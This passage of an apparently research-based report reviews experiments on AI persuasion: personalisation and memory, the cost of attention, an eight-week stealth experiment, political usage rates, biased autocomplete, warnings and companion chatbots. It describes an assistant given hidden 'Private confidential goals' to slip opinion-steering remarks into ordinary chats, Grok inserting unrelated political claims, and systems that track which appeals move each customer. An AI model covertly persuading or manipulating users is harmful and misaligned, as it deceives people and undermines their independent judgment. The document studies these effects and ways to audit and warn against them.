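In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to human experts or AI five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers repeated the donation experiment after four and a half months, with a new £1 bonus, they found no remaining effect from either. Because 1.9 points of the AI's effect persisted in the first follow-up, participants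 probably hadn't only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD. In the second petition experiment, one short conversation raised support for the petition by 0.15 SD. The comparison is rough, and the two teams may not have standardised their results in the same way. The conversation also had a single target, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. The feed shifted opinions without being aimed at any particular one, and it led people to follow new accounts that kept supplying them with posts. A conversation provides no similar continuing exposure unless the user returns for another, and researchers have not established whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

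## What an assistant gains by knowing the user

Users usually reveal something about themselves in their first conversation with an assistant, and many products keep a record of it. This knowledge could make the assistant much more persuasive by helping it pick the arguments most likely to work on each user. Experiments on political opinions have found at most a small gain, but they gave the models only modest amounts of information and mostly tested single conversations.

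### Three things called personalisation

Personalisation means changing replies according to what the system knows or infers about the user. The word covers three practices. An operator can supply the user's traits in advance, such as age, political party and job. The model can respond to what the user has just said. The software can also draw on its record of earlier conversations.

Before the conversation starts, the model might have a profile of the woman who drives forty miles a day and distrusts new taxes, showing that she is 58, lives in the countryside and votes Conservative. During the conversation she mentions that her village has no bus. A memory of earlier conversations might also show that she asked for help with a household budget in March, after her husband lost his job, and that she changed her mind in a previous argument only when the model stopped quoting statistics.

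Social media platforms already inferred people's traits from what they clicked, liked and bought, and advertisers chose which traits to target. The platforms' records go back years, but they mostly cover behaviour rather than what people said when asked about their lives. Feed advertising also lacked dialogue. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, add that the cost of profiling people and writing a message for each of them held targeting back. A language model can write a new version for every reader at very little cost.

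Advertisers also use personal data to decide whom to approach. A company selling hearing aids gains more by finding people who are losing their hearing than by rewording its advertisement for each reader. In experiments on personalised persuasion, researchers usually choose the topic and assign people to it at random, so the results show how much personal data improves the message but not how much it helps in choosing the audience.

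### Microtargeting before conversation

Tailoring a message helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose a campaign for road charging has one argument that raises support by 10 points among town drivers and 6 points among rural drivers, and another that does the reverse. If the two groups are equal in size, using either argument for everyone raises support by 8 points, and giving each group its better argument raises it by 10. But if the effects were 8.4 and 7.6 points instead, tailoring would increase the gain only from 8 points to 8.4.

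Researchers have long disagreed about how much people differ in what persuades them. The question became famous through publicity about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its supposed microtargeting in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck concluded from 59 experiments that political advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them. In 2023, Tappin, Wittenberg and others estimated what campaigns could gain from microtargeting, and Salvi and colleagues cite that work as evidence that microtargeting can persuade.

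The first experiments with language models left "a fragmented picture", as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put it in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found that the tailored messages persuaded them no better than generic ones. Simchon and others had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' personalities, which made them slightly more persuasive. Matz and others reported a clearer benefit. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that personalised messages had significantly more influence in their four studies, which involved 1,788 people and covered subjects such as exercise and charitable giving.

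Matz and others based some of their results on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and such ratings can mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on what they donated.

### What a profile added in conversation

The most precise estimate comes from the large British experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving the system personal information:

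- In the first experiment, they added two things to the model's prompt: the participant's initial agreement score, from 0 to 100, and the reasons the participant had written for it.
- In the second, they trained models on persuasive dialogues, about half of which came with personal information. Besides the score and the reasons, this covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the person.
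- In the second and third, they trained the reward model on data that included the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without personalisation. To isolate its effect, they excluded the control group and compared the final opinions of the two groups that had talked to a persuasive AI, adjusting for each person's initial opinion. They did this separately for each combination of experiment, model type and training method, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

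The effect was 8.5 percentage points without personalisation, and personalisation added 0.43 points (margin of error about ±0.2), a gain of about 5%. The eleven estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94, and four were distinguishable from zero. The prompt to use facts and OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's post-training both made far more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories that people respond to arguments in much the same way.

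The models without personal information could still respond to what participants told them, so the result does not show that adapting to the user has almost no effect. In the first experiment, the personalised model's main advantage was that it started with reasons the other model could have learned by asking. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to dialogue. An advertiser on a feed has no dialogue with the user, so a profile could add more there.

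Another set of studies shows how easily researchers can overestimate the benefit. Lin and others ran three experiments in which chatbots tailored their political arguments to preferences participants had stated. An analysis after the fact ranked personalisation as the chatbots' most effective strategy, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference. A chatbot can tailor its replies most closely to people who say a lot about themselves, and such people may also be easier to persuade.

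### Why GPT-4 seemed to gain more in debates

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They had 900 Americans debate one of 30 topics, such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, and rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

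When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without one. This means that when the AI and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance. Having the profile did not detectably help human opponents, although they had little time to work out how to use it.

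The 81.2% compares a machine that had a profile with a human who did not, though people often quote it as the effect of personalisation. Estimating what the profile added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The ratio of the odds is 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, so the profile raised the odds by roughly 49%. The original paper described this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant. The plausible range runs from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase.

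The experiment had only 150 debates in each of its four groups, too few to distinguish a large benefit from a very small one. Its result is therefore compatible with the gain of 0.43 points in the British experiments, which had hundreds of times as many conversations.

If the profile did help more in the debates, the format is a likely reason. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose a few points. The models in the British study could write at length and cover many arguments, including the one that a profile would have suggested. Participants in the debates were also defending an assigned position, often one they did not hold, so their messages revealed less about their real views and GPT-4 had to rely mostly on the profile. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between debates with and without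 personalisation, and they suspect that any benefit came from which issues GPT-4 raised.

Yazan and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the arguments stayed the same and only the presentation changed. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. A chatbot built on GPT-5.4 then made a fixed set of arguments against the experts. It tailored its explanations to some participants with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and it used a warm tone with some, including greetings, praise and emojis. Others got both or neither. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone weakened the chatbot's effect on people's confidence in the experts, but the two together had about the same effect as the plain version.

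None of these changes detectably altered people's decisions. In every group, most people who had approved the budget turned against it after talking to the chatbot. The tailored version told people it was using their background, which may have seemed clumsy or intrusive, and a subtler version could work better. But the experiment gives no reason to think that familiar analogies make an argument stronger. A profile seems more likely to help the chatbot choose which argument to make.

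### Five days of memory

Giving an assistant a profile of the user is easier to test than giving it memory, which takes time to build up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the software added a running summary of the previous days' conversations to the model's instructions. For another, it added a profile based on a long survey of the participant's personality, life events and interests. The control group's AI retained nothing from one day to the next.

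Participants in both personalised groups noticed the difference, and rated their AI as much more personalised than the control group did. Most other outcomes did not depend on personalisation:

| Outcome | Memory, compared with control | Survey profile, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
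| Plausible suggestions accepted | About 0.5 more | No detectable difference |
| How intimate people felt their conversations were | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Personal details counted in their messages | Rose faster over the five days | No clear difference |
| Willingness to take the AI's advice on day one | Lower | Lower |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice afterwards | No detectable difference | Higher |
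| Regret about sharing information | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Repetition mattered more, and in all three groups people came to see the AI as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kirk and others in which giving the AI access to past chats likewise did not make it more appealing, although people became more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

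The lower willingness to take advice on the first day probably had little to do with what the AI knew about the user. The memory group's AI had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, but it had the same instructions on how to personalise as the survey group's AI. Those instructions may have made its advice less welcome. The gap had narrowed considerably by the final day.

Results from a task on the last day suggest how memory could increase an assistant's influence. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People in the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions but no more of the impossible ones. This is a mild form of influence, and accepting a plausible suggestion is not a mistake.

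The other result is that the number of personal details people revealed rose from day to day in every group, and rose faster when the AI had memory. The number averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed. If this pattern is real, an AI with memory could lead users to reveal more, which would give it more to remember, without users noticing that they had become more open.

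Both findings are tentative because they came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the large number of outcomes examined. A few apparent effects would turn up by chance even if memory did nothing. The difference in the average number of details also fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. But the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 SD, so it could easily have missed small ones. A shift of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale would usually be no more than a few hundredths of an SD. The AI also gave advice rather than arguing for a position, so the study did not measure how much memory would help a model that was trying to persuade.

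### Longer memory, vulnerabilities and individual training

By the final day of that study, the AI had summaries of four conversations. An assistant that someone uses daily could have hundreds within a year, along with emails, calendars and browsing history if the user grants access. It could also infer things the user never said. Akbulut and colleagues told their models to use only the information provided, so their results don't cover this.

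Developers are already building software that uses a longer record of a person to persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuasive dialogue, using insurance sales as its example. For each customer profile, the system stores what happened in earlier conversations and scores how far logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals moved that customer towards agreeing. It updates the record after every turn and tracks concessions made in negotiation. This record contains far more than a basic profile of someone's age and political party. Still, the design shows only that a system can keep such a record, and the gain from using it on real people could be as small as the gain from a basic profile.

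Knowing a user's vulnerabilities may help an assistant persuade them more than knowing their demographics. Teeny and Matz, as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, argue that tailoring a message to a trait should not help if the person attaches little importance to it, and they recommend using personality or moral values instead. Knowing about debt, bereavement or a history of gambling might help even more, especially in selling things, and could also help an operator choose when to make an offer. A recovering gambler might ignore a betting promotion on most days but accept it on a lonely evening. An experiment that fixes the time and topic in advance would miss that difference.

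Researchers can't ethically run the most informative version of this experiment, which would try to exploit vulnerable people and count how many gave in. They can test milder versions. For example, *Sensed but Not Told* examines persuasion that adapts to a person's physiological signals without telling them. Evidence about serious exploitation may have to come from companies' internal records or from court cases, as some of the evidence about social media did.

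An operator could also train a system on whether each individual complied. The reward model in the British experiments learned what tends to change people's minds in general, but it did not keep a long record of what had worked on any one person. When it had personal information, the gains from personalisation were between 0.35 and 0.94 points. The other estimates were between −0.20 and 0.77, so the ranges overlap too much to show that this method worked better.

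Learning from one person is slow when clear outcomes are rare. If one approach succeeds with a user 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, a system would need about 290 attempts with each to identify the better one reliably by ordinary statistical standards. It could act on a good guess much sooner, and it could use evidence from similar users, as social media feeds do. But a feed can record hundreds of reactions from one person in an evening, while an assistant may not learn for weeks whether its user bought insurance.

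## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In almost all the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers picked a topic and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Outside a study, few people open an assistant to hear the case against their own views, so large effects per conversation could add up to very little influence overall. In November 2026, researchers at Columbia and Yale published a field experiment that measured how little, for one issue and one way of introducing the argument.

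### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following work by John Zaller from 1992. A person has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, pointed out that research on AI had mostly measured acceptance, because a paid participant receives the message by design. In its simplest form, the effect on a whole population is

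average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters talk to it. The average voter then moves by 0.2 points. An advertisement that moves its viewers by 1 point and reaches 60% of voters moves the average voter by 0.6 points, three times as much.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is harder and will limit what persuasive systems can do for the foreseeable future. Simon and Altay (2025) made a similar argument about elections in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*. They concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered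 far more. They cite a social media advertising experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to a future in which most people use AI. It predicts that they will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve. The larger effects would come from cheap production, which helps groups with few resources, and from governments that build their preferred narratives into the models they control.

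The 2024 elections are better evidence about AI-generated content in social media feeds than about conversational assistants. Much of the worry then concerned fake images and mass-produced posts, which have to compete for space in feeds. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on 78 election deepfakes argues that generative AI makes misinformation easier to create but no easier to distribute. That is true for a campaign or a propagandist, but a company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention.

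### What attention costs a campaign

Chen and colleagues estimated how much a campaign without its own audience would have to pay to persuade a voter. They ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total, comparing chatbots with videos. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for giving illegal immigrants lower college fees by about 13 percentage points. After five weeks, a little over half of each effect remained. They then simulated real campaigns, including the cost of exposing voters to the message, and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But a campaign could expand its traditional methods much more easily, so they concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat.

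Getting people's attention can account for most of the cost of persuading them with a chatbot, as an example with invented prices shows. A campaign buys online advertisements that invite people to talk to its chatbot. Each click costs 50 cents, and one in twenty people who click stays for the whole conversation. A completed conversation costs $10 in advertising, plus perhaps 5 cents for running the model. If 13 of every 100 completed conversations win somebody over, the campaign spends $1,005 per 100 conversations, or about $77 per supporter, compared with about 38 cents without the advertising.

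Cheaper computing hardly changes this total, but doubling the model's persuasive effect would halve it to about $39. If only one person in fifty stayed to talk, it would rise to $193. Chen and colleagues' chatbots did no better than the videos, but the newer models in the later benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le persuaded about 50% more people than a video did. If getting people's attention cost the same, that improvement would cut the cost per supporter by a third.

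People may also resent the invitation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of a possible contact from a campaign. They randomly varied whether the contact was meant to inform or persuade, and whether it would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged persuasive contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than informative contact, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. Using an AI chatbot instead of a human campaigner had the same kinds of effect.

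However, the use of AI did not clearly reduce people's stated willingness to take part, so disapproval may not keep them away. Participants also judged a description rather than a real conversation. The penalties apply only when a campaign is open about using AI, which gives less scrupulous campaigns a reason to hide it.

### A covert instruction in an everyday assistant

Stealth persuasion avoids the cost of advertising and the disapproval if users don't notice it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran it on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

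People who already used another AI product could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, nobody's assistant had instructions about basic income, the subject of the main experiment. Participants got used to the product and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

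- In the stealth group, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction for eight weeks.
- In the control group, 1,106 people used an unmodified assistant.
- In the single-conversation group, 632 people also used an unmodified assistant, and then had one overtly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

Universal basic income is a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work or money. An AI company might also want to influence opinion on it, since some in the industry see such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

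The hidden instruction appeared in the system prompt under the heading "Private confidential goals". It told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add a sentence or two opposing the participant's view on basic income. If a participant had no view, the researchers chose at random whether the model would argue for or against it. The model could raise the subject only once per conversation and had to leave it out if there was no natural opening. A second model checked the additions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

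Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention, a share that would have taken another 11 weeks to reach at the earlier pace. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

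The final survey asked three questions about basic income and guaranteed incomes. Velez and colleagues compared the stealth group with everyone else before the overt conversations, and the single-conversation group with the control group afterwards.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
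| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Higher ratings for "trying to persuade" (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Higher ratings for bias (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect was only just distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from nothing to 0.069 SD. The 1-point shift in support for monthly payments could easily have been chance. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment period also detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building. Velez and colleagues note that a shift this small could still matter in a close election, but it is a tenth of the effect that the standard kind of experiment found in the same pool of people.

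### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

Many people in the stealth group never met the argument, which dilutes the average. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the effect by the increase in exposure. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% because some mentions of basic income did not argue that side. If the instruction affected people only through such conversations, the whole effect came from that 51%:

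0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Using unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068 among people who received the argument. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the average effect, but that would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The roughly tenfold gap combines a factor of two from people who did not receive the argument and a factor of five from its smaller effect on those who did.

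Participants with more exposure to persuasion did not change their opinions more either. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

The models could persuade people. In a separate test, one overt conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The researchers also tried a similar hidden instruction in the third week, before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and for a random half they told it to present social media positively. This moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction thus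 worked considerably better when the user was already thinking about the subject.

A more likely explanation is that two sentences are a weak argument. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, as the larger experiments on overt persuasion suggest, a passing remark leaves out most of what makes it effective. Four typical mentions would contain as many words about basic income as one overt conversation, but a participant would read them days or weeks apart, in the middle of something else. The remarks also varied in quality. The models often conceded the benefits of basic income before criticising it, but argued for it more directly. The stealth effect was 0.057 SD when the assistant argued in favour and 0.022 SD when it argued against, although the overt conversations moved supporters of basic income more than opponents.

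Some of the gap is probably also due to the effect fading over time. People answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation, but some in the stealth group had last seen the argument weeks earlier. In the large British experiments, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the overt conversation's 0.36 SD would have shrunk to about 0.14. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues found that the effect on those who received the argument was also 0.14 SD. It fell to 0.087 when they included openings from the whole week before the survey.

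Which of those groups participants fell into depended on what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if fading is the reason, the effects of occasional remarks over eight weeks do not accumulate, and most of the effect comes from the last few days. In that case, an operator trying to influence an election would do best to wait until just before it.

### What users notice

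Even with this restrained instruction, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Their trust in it did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. But the researchers paid for ten conversations a week, so the number of messages is weak evidence of whether dissatisfied customers would leave.

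An operator can reach more people if its chatbot raises a subject that users haven't asked about, but this is hard to miss. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated matters, from baseball to sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues argue that to persuade more people, an operator has to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and that either makes the effort easier to detect.

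They also suggest that outsiders could detect subtler steering by repeatedly sending assistants the same prompts and checking whether the answers become more political. The results of their own experiment are encouraging for such audits. If an assistant raises a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor who samples 87 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Recognising the remark as part of a pattern would take a larger sample and a comparison with an unmodified assistant. An operator could also target only certain users, so an auditor using a new account might never see anything unusual.

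The experiment could overstate or understate how much persuasion occurs in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer. Their payments and economic prompts also created more opportunities for persuasion than people's own habits would. Other features of the experiment could make it understate the effect. It changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources when it searches the web. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

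Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and people willing to try an unfamiliar assistant may not respond like everybody else. The first result was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so it is unknown how long the effects on views of basic income last.

### How often people bring up politics

Conversational AI has its easiest opportunities to persuade people about politics when they raise the subject themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, during one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. At that second rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every twenty weeks. Requests for advice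 on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01% of conversations.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an earlier analysis by Free Systems, used data that Anthropic had released for April and May. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. This means that about 0.015% of US conversations were mainly about politics and ended in advice or a recommendation, which is close to the September figure for voting advice, although not all political advice concerns voting. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic and cover only Claude, which people use heavily for business and homework. Users of other assistants may have different habits.

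Politics may make up about as large a share of these conversations as it did of social media feeds. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to say that about 6% of what users saw in their feeds was political, which is almost the same as the broad figure for Claude. But at that rate, someone who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening would see about 12 political ones, selected by the platform. Someone who has ten conversations a week with Claude would touch on politics about once every twelve days, usually on a subject they chose. The feed therefore has many more chances to influence its user, even if each one is weaker.

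Political use also rises sharply around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primary elections in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a far larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity reached just over 1% of use in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. The 2024 figure covers all of Anthropic's products and a longer period, so the two are not directly comparable, but the increase is probably real.

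### Voters who ask for advice

A voter who asks an assistant for a recommendation is already paying attention and is inclined to accept the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to help keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the two-person final round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced.

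Claude's advice served a goal the voter had set herself, so this was not an attempt to change her politics. But an operator that wanted to favour Bass could have produced the same answer. Anthropic found that most people who discussed the midterms wanted information, such as where candidates stood. It also found that requests to weigh the options or make the choice were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so they are easier to persuade. They may also vote within days or minutes of asking, which leaves little time for an effect to fade.

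The number of votes at stake is still modest. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a judicial race, 1% of them ask an assistant whom to choose, and a slanted answer changes the vote of one in five who ask. That changes 400 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. The total would grow in proportion to the number who ask. Slanted voting advice is also easier to check than a remark made in a conversation about household bills, because an auditor could ask the assistant the same question.

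### Suggestions while writing

Assistants also influence people who are not asking for information. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be able to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, the AI completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

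On a scale from 1 to 5, people who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position. The shift appeared even among those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The half-point shift was about as large as the one from the overt conversation on basic income, though most of these participants saw nothing wrong. The two studies used different questions and participants, so the match may be a coincidence, but it casts doubt on the idea that persuasion people don't notice must be weak. Writing an essay keeps people thinking about the issue, unlike Velez and colleagues' conversations about household finances, and suggestions appear just as the writers are deciding what to say.

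But the researchers again chose the subject, so the result measures acceptance, not how often people would receive such suggestions in daily life. Most of what people write at work has no political content. A biased writing tool would be most likely to sway people writing letters to officials, school essays and posts about the news. The experiments do not show how much of that writing people do with suggestions switched on, or how long the shift lasts.

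### Warnings about persuasion

Persuasion that reaches people will matter less if they can learn to resist it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds about either housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions.

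The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. The true protection could be somewhat greater than 48%, because some of the change in both groups would have happened without persuasion, and a warning can't prevent that part. The model usually argued against a person's initial view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

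The content of a warning seems to matter. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Naaman's team warned users that the AI could make mistakes, as ChatGPT's disclaimer does, and its biased writing suggestions still worked. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead described a motive to persuade. People who suspect a motive can discount a one-sided case even when every fact in it is true, but knowing that a machine sometimes errs gives them no reason to expect its errors to favour one side. However, the three studies also differed in many other ways, and no experiment has yet compared these notices directly.

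The warning might also make people less receptive to arguments they should accept, such as a correction of a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand tested it only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and participants saw it once, immediately before a conversation. People may pay little attention to a notice that appears under every reply for months.

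## Simulated friendship and romance

Millions of people talk to chatbots for company and return by choice. A companion chatbot is one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Its operator doesn't have to buy the user's attention, and a user who is fond of it may find it painful to stop. Trials have found that this attachment can grow within weeks, but they have found much less change, for better or worse, in how lonely or unhappy the average user is.

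### How software plays a friend

Making an existing language model act like a friend takes little extra software. For an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a character called Jessie, using a prompt that made its replies caring and friendly but not too enthusiastic. After every ten messages from the user, the software had the model summarise what it had learned about that person in at most 200 words, for use in later conversations. If the user went quiet for two minutes, the software prompted the model to check in, for instance by asking whether the user was still there.

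An earlier Jessie ran on a weaker model. In one version, the software delayed each reply in proportion to its length, as if somebody were typing. When the researchers told people that this Jessie was human, 37% believed it.

Commercial products offer a wider choice of personas. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Character.AI users can pick a character someone else has made or create one by specifying a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. The character may be a mentor, a therapist, a fictional figure or a lover. Some companion chatbots also start conversations, with messages such as "Are you mad at me?" Many write as though they had feelings and a past. They might mention a bad day or an old fear, and people tend to respond to such disclosures by confiding something of their own.

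The replies also follow the user's mood. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Lerman and Chu analysed more than 30,000 excerpts from companion conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The chatbots typically met sadness with sympathy and happiness with celebration, which is how people build closeness. They also tended to play along when users were abusive. People post the exchanges they find memorable or disturbing, so the excerpts don't show typical conversations.

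General-purpose assistants have moved in the same direction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 on how strongly their replies invited a relationship. Scores rose by almost a point a year.

### Attachment to people on a feed

Social media feeds also produce attachments. Someone who watches an influencer every day may know her kitchen, her children and the story of her divorce, while the influencer doesn't know they exist. Psychologists call this one-sided bond parasocial. It can be strong enough to cause grief, as when Reddit users mourned the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

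But an influencer makes the same posts for everyone and can't ask one follower why she is sad. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that a companion chatbot responds to the individual, is available at any hour, and reliably validates the user's feelings without seeming to judge. It can also appeal to the user for care. A celebrity can do little of this for each fan, and even a close friend isn't always available or sympathetic. The list is De Freitas's own classification rather than a measurement, but it explains why a fan's parasocial bond with a celebrity is a poor guide to how strong attachment to a chatbot might become.

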